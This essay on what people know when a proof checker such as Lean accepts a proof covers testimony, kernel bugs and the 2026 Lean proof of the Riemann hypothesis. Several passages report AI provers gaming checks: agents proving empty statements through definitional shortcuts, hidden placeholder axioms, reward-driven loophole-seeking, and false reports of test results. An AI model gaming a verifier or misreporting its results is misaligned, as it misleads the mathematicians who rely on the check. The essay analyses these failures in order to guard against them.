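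It is less clear who can benefit from a transparent checker. Appel and Haken understood their program because they designed it, but many people who read "accepts" couldn't describe a single rule that Lean's kernel applies. If the program only has to be transparent to experts, these readers also depend on the experts' word. If it has to be transparent to the reader, few people gain a priori knowledge from it. Even a mathematician who knows the rules may find that the kernel's logic differs from her usual reasoning. She could follow any step she chose to look at, but this would be more like following a pedantic colleague's reasoning than a faster version of her own.

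Duede and Davey also say that the opaque genius, however good their record, doesn't give us mathematical knowledge. This seems too strict if it means that we wouldn't know the theorem at all. Burge remarked in 1993 that most of us first knew Pythagoras' theorem by taking someone's word for it. A schoolchild may find the teacher's reasoning as opaque as the genius's. It is more plausible that the child knows the theorem, but not in the way a mathematician does.

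### What Burge took back

Burge's account of computers relied on a view of testimony that he has since abandoned. In "Content Preservation" (1993), he argued that a priori knowledge can pass from one person to another. In an example of Graham's, Sally knows a priori that 65,537 is prime and tells Rick. Rick has to hear her words, but Burge thought hearing them only triggers Rick's understanding, much as a diagram triggers geometrical reasoning. Both Rick's warrant for believing Sally and his knowledge that 65,537 is prime could then be a priori.

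In *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, Christensen and Kornblith (1997) objected that a diagram and an assertion play different roles. Suppose Mary tells Ben there is a stop sign on the corner. If Ben learns that he hallucinated the conversation, he loses his warrant for the belief, so hearing Mary did more than put an idea into his head. They also compared hearing the time from Mary with reading it off a clock. In both cases, Ben perceives a conventional sign for the time and does not consciously reason about whether its source is reliable. They could find no difference that would make one belief a priori and the other empirical.

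Reading a checker's output is like both of Ben's cases. If a mathematician learns that she only dreamed she saw "accepts" on her screen, she loses her warrant for believing the theorem unless she has a separate one. But someone who followed a short proof in a dream could wake up, find that the argument still worked, and know the theorem.

In *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, Malmgren (2006) criticized Burge's reasons for thinking that perception plays only a triggering role. As she read him, perception contributes to a belief's warrant only if the person consciously reasons from the perception to the belief, or if the two are about the same thing. But someone may see that the lights are on in a professor's office and believe that the professor is in. The belief isn't about lights, and the person need not have consciously reasoned about them, yet clearly some of the warrant comes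 from seeing them. Graham replies that Burge never relied on the matching requirement. Burge offered several considerations that together made his view plausible, including a thought experiment about creatures whose assertions pass directly into one another's minds without sounds or marks.

*A Priori Testimony Revisited* (Malmgren 2013) restates a more general objection. We normally believe what we are told partly because we believe that a particular person said it. That belief gives us a reason, and our warrant for it can only be empirical. Similarly, a reader believes that a proof is valid partly because she believes that a particular checker accepted a particular file.

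By 2011 Burge had changed his mind. He now holds that accurately perceiving words is part of the ability by which human beings understand one another, so the warrant this ability supplies is always empirical, if only barely. The creatures in his thought experiment might still have a priori warrant, but we don't communicate as they do. A diagram can prompt sound reasoning even if it is badly drawn or irrelevant, but someone who misreads an assertion may come to believe something that nobody asserted.

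The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* reports that Burge came to see the earlier view as a large mistake, and that none of his critics had identified the specific problem that convinced him. Begby finds it odd that Burge presents the point as new, because Malmgren had already explored it in detail.

### How much of the computer argument survives?

Burge claimed that Appel and Haken's warrant did not depend on a premise about the reliability of computers, and that it was a priori. He kept the Acceptance Principle and still regards our basic warrant for believing others as an entitlement that requires no inference, so he can give up the second claim and keep the first.

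Even after the retraction, a person may be entitled to believe a printout without reasoning from computers' track record, just as a hearer may be entitled to believe a speaker. But Burge's 1998 conclusion was about accepting what printouts present as true, and people have to read a printout to do that. If they understand it as they understand speech, their warrant is empirical by Burge's later standard. Tymoczko would then be right that we know the four-colour theorem empirically, but wrong that we need his premise about reliability.

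Duede and Davey could answer that we learn from the printout only that the reasoning took place. They admit that searching one's memory for a lemma is also a little like an empirical investigation, but the mathematician who finds the memory believes the lemma because of the reasoning she remembers. Likewise, they say Appel and Haken believed the theorem because of the reasoning the computer did for them.

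However, the mathematician went through that reasoning herself, and her memory preserves the result. Nobody went through the computer's reasoning about all 1,834 configurations, so there was nothing in anyone's mind to preserve. Burge himself now distinguishes memory from communication on similar grounds. Memory can preserve a belief without adding anything, while understanding an assertion requires recognising a new fact, that somebody presented something as true. Someone who reads the word "accepts" also learns a new fact, that the checker accepted the proof.

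The a priori part of the extension therefore looks doubtful to anyone who accepts Burge's reasons for changing his mind. The extension's distinction between transparent checkers and opaque networks is more robust, because it is an advantage to be able to explain why a checker is right instead of relying only on its track record, whether or not the resulting warrant is a priori.

Following a proof may not be purely a priori either. A mathematician who reaches page 90 of a proof may go back to page 12 to check what a lemma states. If she misreads it, she may draw a false conclusion from a sound proof. In Burge's early terms, her eyes are a rational resource. By his later standard, reading correctly seems to be part of her route to the theorem, which would make her warrant barely empirical too.

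Christensen and Kornblith raise a similar doubt about memory. Psychologists have found that people partly reconstruct their memories from their other beliefs. Suppose Sophie and Sam each remember that the Vikings reached North America before Columbus, and would have forgotten this if it didn't fit their other beliefs about Vikings. Sophie's other beliefs come from an excellent course, while Sam's come from a book in which a crackpot claims the Vikings invented the light bulb but doesn't mention who reached America first. Christensen and Kornblith judge that only Sophie's memory justifies her belief. If the beliefs that sustain a memory affect its warrant, then the warrant for a remembered lemma may also depend on things the mathematician learned by experience.

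Malmgren rejects this extension of the argument. She thinks testimony is never a priori but deductive reasoning can be, even when it relies on memory. If she is right, following a proof differs in kind from reading a checker's result, whereas on Christensen and Kornblith's view the two differ mainly in degree, at least for long proofs.

The difference between a priori and empirical warrant matters less here than the length of the debate might suggest. If an implant passed a checker's verdict directly into someone's understanding, like the assertions in Burge's thought experiment, that person might have a priori warrant by his later standard, while someone who read the same verdict on a screen would have empirical warrant. It would be strange if this made the theorem any safer to build on.

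### What mathematicians want from a proof

Line Edslev Andersen, Hanne Andersen and Henrik Kragh Sørensen observe in *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2021) that many mathematicians want several experts to have checked a proof before they will use its result without checking it themselves. Their explanation is that experts with different backgrounds and preferences check proofs in different ways, so each additional expert who finds no error makes a serious error less likely. For instance, one might check each inference while another tries the argument on a familiar example.

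As with a second checker, the gain from consulting more experts depends on their making different mistakes. Suppose a proof has an 80% chance of being sound before anyone reviews it, and each expert passes 95% of sound proofs and 20% of faulty ones. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that the proof is sound rises to 95% after one expert passes it and 99.8% after three do.

There is reason to run a formal proof through checkers written by different people, but all those checkers apply the same rules to the same formal statement. An expert may also notice that a result contradicts a known example or would have surprising consequences elsewhere, and a checker isn't designed to look for either. So ten checkers cannot fully replace ten experts, even if each checker is much less likely than any expert to miss an invalid step.

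Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, is stricter about what it takes to know a theorem. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he responds to OpenAI's release on 6 October 2026 of 722 articles with new mathematical results, many with Lean code. Friedman believes mathematical claims verified in Lean, but considers believing them on that basis to be basically an appeal to authority. He says he won't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

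Friedman takes this standard from René Descartes, who proposed to accept nothing until he was entirely convinced of it. Descartes knew this was impractical for most worldly matters, but Friedman thinks mathematicians can do it because the things they study are abstract. He also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who resists every claim until compelled to accept it. On Friedman's view, Lean mechanises the skeptic's role. But a person who takes on that role also learns something. For example, someone who tries and fails to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points will come to see why it can cross at no more than two.

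Many people believe a Lean certificate because people they respect have told them that Lean is dependable. They have neither read the kernel's code nor run it, so "appeal to authority" describes their belief fairly. The phrase is less fair to someone who knows the rules, runs two independent checkers and can inspect any step, because that person relies on tools but does not have to defer to anyone's opinion about the proof.

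Friedman's standard would also exclude much of what mathematicians ordinarily count as knowledge, because most of them use many results whose proofs they haven't worked through. Citing such a result is an appeal to authority in the same sense. Friedman could accept this, since he recommends skepticism as a method and goes on believing verified results, but then his complaint would apply to those citations as well as to Lean.

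The blogger sunshowers (2026), in *When science communicators spread misinformation*, takes nearly the opposite view. Mathematicians have historically established that a result was valid by understanding its proof, and systems like Lean are meant to separate establishing validity from understanding. A person can then be confident of a result they don't understand, provided they are confident that the formal system is sound and that the software implements it correctly. The implementation can be faulty, as with the Lean soundness bug that Xena mentions, but neither condition requires anyone to understand the proof.

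This is right about validity, but *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Louadi, 2026) separates the validity of a derivation from two other things a user has to establish: whether the formal statement means what people intended and whether the result matters. A kernel can check only validity. For ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, the formal proofs came to 20.6 megabytes, while the statements that people needed to inspect came to 55.6 kilobytes, less than 1/370 of that size. Those statements contained 218 specially written definitions, so inspecting them still required experts. A mathematician could work through the statements herself and rely on the kernel for the proofs, so that she would understand what a theorem said and know from the checker that it was true.

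DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, don't think this is enough for a theorem to enter mathematics. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that mathematicians come to accept a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising, generalising and using it. This process depends on human attention, which is scarce, and they compare OpenAI's 722 manuscripts to industrial pollution because nobody has time to absorb them all. They have a good point about attention. But in 1979 that process was also the main way to find out whether a long proof was valid. If a kernel can now check validity, mathematicians can give their attention to the statements and to the proofs they most want to understand.

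The clearest shortcoming of a checker's verdict is that it does not provide understanding. Hullman (2026), in *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, quotes the mathematician William Thurston's view that success in mathematics depends on whether the work helps people think more clearly about the subject. She also discusses Terence Tao's thought experiment in which an AI system produces a cancer treatment that has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a large clinical trial, but no human understands how it was found. Critics replied that a dying patient would of course take it. The patient has good reason to, but a researcher who hoped to adapt the treatment to another cancer might have little information to work from.

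The same is true of much simpler proofs. Suppose √2 were a fraction a/b in lowest terms. Then a² = 2b², so a² is even, and therefore so is a. If a = 2c, then 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c² and b is even too. That contradicts a/b being in lowest terms. Someone who has followed this argument can see that it also works for √3, with "divisible by 3" in place of "even". They can also see why it fails for √4, since a² can be divisible by 4 when a is not, as when a = 2. Someone who knows only that Lean accepted a proof for √2 may be just as sure that √2 is irrational, but would have to ask about √3 separately.

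## What can go wrong when a proof checker says yes?

Someone who believes a theorem because Lean accepted a proof of it can be mistaken even if Lean worked perfectly. In November 2026, Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who writes the Xena blog, set out four questions to ask about a Lean project first, especially if an AI system wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem people have in mind?
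2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

Buzzard was responding to disagreement over OpenAI's October release, in which 290 results came with Lean code. Some people thought the code guaranteed that a paper was right, while others thought it showed very little, because Lean had recently had a serious bug and AI systems sometimes cheat to pass a check. Buzzard thinks the code can be strong evidence, but only once someone has answered all four questions. Nobody had yet done so for many of OpenAI's papers, though he had no reason to expect bad answers.

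### Does the statement match the theorem?

Buzzard's misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem, written in Lean as "∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n", is false because Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0. Any mathematician who knows Lean could spot the error, because the statement is one line long and uses only familiar terms.

Other statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines that are not in Mathlib. Axiom Math's statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. These include definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

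The classification of finite simple groups is the theorem that every such group belongs to a certain list. If a faulty definition left a real group off the list, the formal statement would be false, and Lean should reject any proof of it. But a successful proof doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad. If one entry on the list accidentally covered every finite simple group, the statement would be trivially true, so a reader still has to look for mistakes of that kind.

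Even careful people often get formal statements wrong. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people formalised and reviewed statements from 50 papers in a leading journal. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the 50, which the team fixed before releasing the dataset. For another seven, the journal paper itself had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. By early October, the maintainers of FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had made 511 corrections of this kind.

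Some mistakes come from Lean's conventions. For natural numbers, Lean defines both 2 − 3 and 2/0 as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may change meaning. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) searched for such hazards in 13 versions of five problem collections that developers use to test AI provers. Their software flagged 4,833 possible faults in roughly 10,000 problems. Many of these faults may be duplicates or harmless, but in 398 cases the software also produced a certificate that a computer can check, showing, for example, that the statement was false or trivially true.

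These figures come mostly from statements without proofs. Fewer of the statements proved in Lean should be wrong, because a false statement would have no proof. The remaining mistakes will tend to make a theorem weaker or easier to prove than the one people meant. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a human reviewer found that three of seven AI-written formalisations that had counted as successful did not represent the original theorem. One covered only one direction of an "if and only if" statement. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project to formalise research in economics and computation, describes another subtle mistake, in which the code assumes a claim that it should prove.

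About 38 of OpenAI's 290 Lean files (13%) do not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI said only that the code went with the papers. For example, one paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the main result. A reader who concluded that Lean had checked the conjecture would be wrong, although neither Lean's output nor OpenAI's description contained a false claim about it.

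The danger is greater when the AI system that writes the proof can also write the definitions. Suppose someone asks an agent to prove that every "stable" network has some property. The agent could make its proof valid but empty by defining "stable" so that no network qualifies. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that a swarm of AI agents got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof. The count comes from Paglieri and colleagues' 2026 case study of cheating in research swarms. It covers one swarm, so it isn't a general rate for AI-written proofs. The best protection is for someone other than the prover to set the statement and its definitions beforehand.

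### Does the code compile?

Code compiles if Lean processes all of it without reporting an error. When Anthropic asked Buzzard about its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he declined to make any claims until he had seen the code compile. He also put the code in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of his computer, because unfamiliar code could in theory delete his files.

Outsiders can do this on a fairly large scale. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled 96 projects from OpenAI's library to compare the structure of AI-written and human proofs. But the largest projects are getting harder to recheck. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, mentions a project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries with over a billion. He says the current way of running independent checkers doesn't work for projects of this size.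 Most people who believe a theorem from such a project will therefore have to rely on someone else's word that the code compiled.

A sound proof may also stop compiling because Lean has changed. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a small website applied the four questions to the 26 Lean files behind its pages. Two of the files no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean. A claim that code compiles should therefore include the Lean version.

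Successful compilation may not show that a statement is true. Buzzard's misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false, but it compiles without errors because his file defines the statement without proving it. The difference between stating and proving is easy to overlook because mathematicians often use "theorem" for both a statement and its proof.

### Does the code prove the statement?

Lean users can write "sorry" where a proof should go and work on the rest. Lean then assumes the missing part and normally prints a warning. A theorem remains unproved if any lemma it relies on contains "sorry", even if the theorem's own proof looks complete.

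Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and a placeholder appears in the list as an axiom. The Lean community's guidelines therefore require a proof to use only Lean's standard axioms. The list can also show when a proof relied on Lean's compiler for a calculation instead of having the kernel check it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend forbidding or restricting this use of the compiler, because the compiler is a much larger program than the kernel and its bugs have led Lean to accept contradictions.

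Searching the code for the word "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof, doesn't catch every incomplete proof. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) listed the axioms behind every compiled proof by three AI provers on four sets of problems. On PutnamBench, a set of problems from a university mathematics contest, the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had 44 apparent successes that compiled and passed a search for the word, but 19 of them depended on a placeholder. With other methods and budgets, the counts for the same model and problems were 4 of 13, 8 of 18 and 11 of 27. Across the four counts, 31% to 44% of the apparent successes were not proofs.

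Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that had the same effect in at least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2. A tactic reported success although the kernel had not checked a finished theorem in the normal way, and the usual warning did not appear. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that provers trained by reinforcement learning, in which developers reward outputs that succeed, will find any loophole that increases the reward. A prover can do this without intending to cheat, as with false reports of test results.

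An axiom list needs some interpretation. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that a shortcut in a definition does not appear in the list, because it changes what the statement means and not how the code proves it. A change in the list can also be harmless. When Artificial Wasteland moved to the newest release of Lean, the axiom of choice, one of Lean's standard axioms, was added to the lists for eight theorems, but their meaning did not change.

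The list also doesn't replace trust in other people. The Lean reference manual explains that one of Lean's simpler checks is meaningful only if the people who wrote any imported libraries were honest and had run the check themselves. That may be a reasonable assumption for Mathlib, which many experts review, but it is a large one for a library that an AI system has just written.

### Is the proof valid?

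Once a reader is satisfied about the first three questions, the remaining risk is that the kernel accepted a proof it should have rejected. This could happen because Lean's rules of logic allow a contradiction or because the kernel applies sound rules incorrectly.

Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, considers Lean's rules in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Most mathematicians learned to think of set theory as the foundation of their subject, but Lean is built on type theory. Hales finds some reassurance in a 1997 paper by Werner that translates set theory into a type theory like Lean's. The paper also translates a version of type theory into set theory, with extra assumptions about very large infinite sets.

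Werner and Carneiro showed that if either Lean's rules or standard set theory with those extra assumptions is free of contradictions, so is the other. A contradiction in Lean's rules would therefore shock set theorists too. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) go further and prove that the two systems prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which are statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. These results are about Lean's rules and do not show that the program follows them.

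A proof checker can accept an invalid proof. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Lean's kernel accepted the invalid disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language.

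The disproof was worthless because it depended on two unrelated bugs, one in Lean's kernel and one in Nanoda, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan used the kernel bug to construct a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the bug could have let someone "prove" any theorem. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report. Nanoda's bug had been public and fixed for about a week by then, but the version that accepted the disproof was out of date.

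People noticed the problem quickly partly because the claim was so surprising. Extensive testing had never found a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, so many mathematicians would have thought any disproof unlikely to be correct. A false proof of an obscure but plausible lemma might have gone unnoticed. But de Moura says that ordinary Lean code could not have reached the bug, so an honest author was very unlikely to have a false proof accepted because of it.

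Lean stores a complete record of each proof so that other programs can recheck it, and these records take up a lot of memory. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, compares this to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare doesn't work either. He says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error of this kind after a proof assistant's own kernel had missed it.

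Paulson prefers a kernel with fewer built-in principles. Developers of systems like Isabelle derive features such as recursive functions from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in the derivation can't produce a contradiction. Developers of type theories have often added these features directly to the kernel, which saves a lot of work but makes undetected bugs more likely. He admits that Isabelle has also had bugs and recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness.

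In his postmortem, published two days later, de Moura argues that independent checkers still work, because the false disproof needed a separate bug in each program, but that users must keep both programs up to date. A further search, with help from an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, found other programming mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. This is good evidence that a second checker can catch what the first one misses. But people found these mistakes by hunting for bugs, not by rechecking a proof that someone had believed, so this isn't quite the example that Paulson said was missing.

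Keeping checkers up to date is important. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two checkers has a 5% chance of containing a bug that a determined person could exploit. If these chances are independent, the chance that both contain one is 0.25%. But if one checker is out of date and its bug is already public, the person needs a new bug only in the other, so the chance rises to 5%. Independence also matters because checkers can share bugs. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had adapted the relevant part from that kernel.

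By October, Lean's developers were shipping four additional kernels with Lean, two of them with correctness proofs, and a command that rechecks a project with all of them. Breitner, who helps develop Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people found very few bugs of this kind for many years. Discoveries spiked briefly in 2026, when AI models became good at finding such bugs. He has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. DeepSeek's hidden placeholders don't necessarily contradict this, since a model can learn to produce outputs that pass without trying to exploit anything.

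### A checked theorem with an unchecked written proof

The Lean version of a proof may use a different argument from the prose version that mathematicians usually read. In September 2026, OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time under a smooth outside force. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared parts of the two proofs and found that those parts did not match. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that the Lean check does not establish that the written argument is right.

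Bastounis and colleagues begin with a much simpler case. Suppose someone wants to prove that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A faulty proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 while p(0) = 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it returned a proof with the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted that proof even though the written proof was wrong.

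The written Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version differ in a lemma that bounds the size of a function and its first *m* derivatives, or rates of change. The written lemma uses the first *m* + 4 derivatives of another function, while the Lean lemma uses the first *m* + 5, which makes the Lean result weaker. For example, when *m* = 0, if the other function had small derivatives up to the fourth but a huge fifth one, the written bound would be small and the Lean bound would not. The Lean code also estimates the effect of pressure by a different method and reaches a different bound.

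Such differences arise when the AI system only has to produce code that Lean accepts. The system can use the written proof as a guide, but if a step is wrong or awkward, it will be quicker to prove the result another way. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving ambiguities is in general harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This result concerns the hardest cases, so an expert can still compare a particular lemma with its Lean version, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

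Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the mismatch. But a mathematician who wants to use the written lemma in another proof can't cite the Lean check as evidence for that lemma. They would need to study the lemma's written proof or ask someone to formalise that exact lemma.

People can still review written proofs, though they make mistakes too. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of the ten results that OpenAI announced in August. No confirmed substantive error in a main result remained, although one reviewer found parts of one proof too compressed to verify. One apparent error arose because PDF text-extraction software dropped a bar over a symbol, turning the probability of failure into the probability of success.

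### Errors of the instrument and errors of description

The false Collatz disproof was an instrument error, because the kernel accepted a proof that broke the rules. DeepSeek's hidden placeholders are a borderline case. Lean as a whole can be faulted for reporting success without a warning, but a user who had listed the axioms would have seen that the proofs were incomplete.

Even when Lean's kernel works perfectly, people may say or assume that it checked a different statement or proof from the one it did. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the statement in Lean, the theorem in the published paper and the achievement that people advertise. The kernel's verdict applies only to the first. For example, six kernels accepted all 26 Lean files at the website Artificial Wasteland, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. The site is a minor source and was auditing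 itself.

The two kinds of error need different remedies. A second kernel may expose a bug in the first, but it will also accept a misdescribed theorem, because the proof is valid. Only someone who compares the formal statement with the claim can find that mistake. The errors also undermine different beliefs. People who learn of a kernel bug have reason to recheck any proof that the faulty version accepted. Learning that a paper overstated its Lean result gives them reason to doubt that paper's claim, but not the kernel's reliability.

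## What was taken on trust when the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was accepted?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no written paper. A prose version that he drafted with Claude had run past 250,000 pages, and he said he had not yet mastered all of the mathematics.

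The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They went through Buzzard's four questions and wrote that they "hereby certify" that the formal statement and the proof are correct. Nobody could yet explain the whole proof, so everyone who accepted the theorem relied on verification reports, other people's word, or both.

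### The formal statement

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros are complex numbers with real part 1/2.

Mathlib's one-line definition of the hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The definition excludes 1 because Lean gives the zeta function a value there, much as it does for 2/0, even though the function is infinite at that point.

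One wrong symbol could have made the statement trivially true. If *n* could be any complex number, every *s* would equal −2(*n* + 1) for some *n*, so the definition would exclude every zero.

According to the communities, experts in Lean and number theory vetted the definition carefully. The published record supports this claim. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described a project to build the theory of these functions in Mathlib, including a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. They also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would have been difficult if the definitions were badly wrong. Their paper appeared 16 months before Alpöge's release, so neither Alpöge nor Claude chose the statement to suit the proof.

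### Sutherland's table

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, posted a table of checks that he had run with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These are the main entries from Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, as they stood at 22:05 UTC on 20 November, about 16 hours before the certification:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules (files of Lean code) | Pass, no errors |
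| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Replay every module through Lean's own kernel | Pass |
| nanoda on the full export | Accepts, exit 0, after 27 min 42 s |
| con-leche, newest version, on the full export | Accepts 1,468,418 declarations, exit 0, after 3 min 15 s |
| lean4lean, module by module | Pass, five modules only after a rerun |
| Lean's own kernel on the full export | Still running |
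| con-leche and con-ron, older versions | Declined, exit 2, "not a rejection" |

The five theorems are the Riemann hypothesis and four others, including its analogue for Dirichlet L-functions. The export is a single file of about 62 gigabytes containing the finished proof in the format that checkers read. Declarations are the individual definitions and theorems in that file.

The last entry would alarm someone who knew only that 0 means success, because neither con-leche nor con-ron, the two checkers with correctness proofs of their own, had returned 0. Sutherland explains that the older versions, which came with a release of Lean, don't support one kind of data type that the proof uses. They therefore neither accepted nor rejected the proof. A reader would have needed to know the programs' conventions to learn this from the number 2, and would have needed the log to learn the reason.

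The five reruns were needed because lean4lean had reached its default step limit on those modules. It accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. A higher limit only gives lean4lean time to finish applying the same rules, so it can't make an invalid proof valid. Raising it is therefore different from asking a language-model judge again until it gives the desired score.

The communities wrote in their certification that Lean's official kernel was among the programs that had checked the exported proof. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the kernel's runs on the full export still had no verdict on the morning of 22 November. The kernel had by then accepted every module separately, so the communities may have conflated the two checks. If so, they made a small error of description, which gives no reason to doubt the theorem. Buzzard was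 also still waiting for a full run of Comparator, Lean's tool for confirming that a project proves a given statement, though the part of the run that compares statements had already passed.

### Readings, reports and testimony

The evidence for the theorem passed through several hands, and each link calls for a different kind of trust.

| Link | What it is | How a reader could avoid relying on it |
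|---|---|---|
| Exit code 0 from nanoda or con-leche | Instrument reading, for someone who sees it | Run the checker again |
| The rows of Sutherland's table | Human testimony, resting partly on an agent's work | Open the logs, or run the checks again |
| Dozens of people's reports of the same export | Human testimony about instrument readings | Compile the library and compare the result |
| Experts' vetting of the formal statement | Human testimony about their own reading | Read the definitions |
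| The certification | Testimony of a group | Work through the four questions |

If Claude Code started nanoda and then told Sutherland that nanoda had accepted the proof, Sutherland had only an agent's report at that moment, like sample C, "I ran the test suite and all 412 tests pass". He could have seen nanoda's output for himself by opening the log. He vouched for the rows by publishing them under his own name, whoever typed them. He also posted logs, so readers can check some rows against the programs' output, although a log is only text and someone could in principle forge one.

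The communities wrote that dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same export. People can compare large files by computing a hash of each, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anything in the file did. Their agreement makes it very unlikely that a faulty computer, a tampered download or an invented test run explains Sutherland's results, but it can't rule out a bug in Lean, which they all used.

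Bach and Harnish class "certify" as a confirmative, and the communities met the requirement for such an act by describing the procedure that led to their belief. But they referred readers to Sutherland's page for an overview of the checks, so treating the table and the certification as two separate pieces of evidence would count some of the evidence twice.

### A checker with its own proof

Most checkers earn trust through testing and use. Con-leche also comes with a formal proof about itself. De Moura explains that it shows any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. This means everything in the collection can be interpreted in terms of sets so that all the theorems are true. A contradiction can't be true, so con-leche's method can never accept a proof of one.

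The false Collatz disproof depended on programming mistakes in two checkers. Con-leche's proof rules out mistakes of that kind in its checking code, including ones that no tester has thought of. It also addresses the worry that Lean's rules of logic are flawed. Testing a checker with planted errors cannot provide as much assurance, because a checker that catches 3,000 of them may still miss the next one.

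The proof has its own presuppositions:

- Lean's official kernel checked it, so a bug in that kernel could have let a faulty correctness proof through.
- The set theory it uses has to be free of contradictions.
- The compiler and other software that turn con-leche's code into a running program have to work properly.
- Its formal statement has to express what people take it to mean, as with any theorem in Lean.

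The first of these is only partly circular. People wanted con-leche in part to guard against bugs in the official kernel. But a kernel bug could mislead anyone about the Riemann hypothesis only if it had spoiled con-leche's correctness proof, con-leche contained a real mistake as a result, and Alpöge's proof depended on that mistake.

No work on con-leche could remove the second assumption. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so any proof of its consistency has to assume something beyond the system. Bresolin and Mamino specify that standard set theory needs infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals" to match Lean's rules. These are infinite sizes so large that standard set theory can't prove they exist.

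If Lean's rules are consistent and the proof obeys them, the Riemann hypothesis is true whether or not inaccessible cardinals exist. The hypothesis is equivalent to Robin's inequality, a statement about the sum of a whole number's divisors, and Maier reports that a Lean project has derived this inequality from Alpöge's result. If the hypothesis were false, some number would violate the inequality, and a long enough calculation would show that it did. Lean could also prove the result of that calculation, which would contradict the theorem it had already proved.

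Con-ron reduces the reliance on the third assumption. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation follows con-leche's checking method. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to have the same bug, so a proof that passes both programs is better protected against compiler bugs than one that passes only one of them.

### Claude in the proof, the checks and the checker

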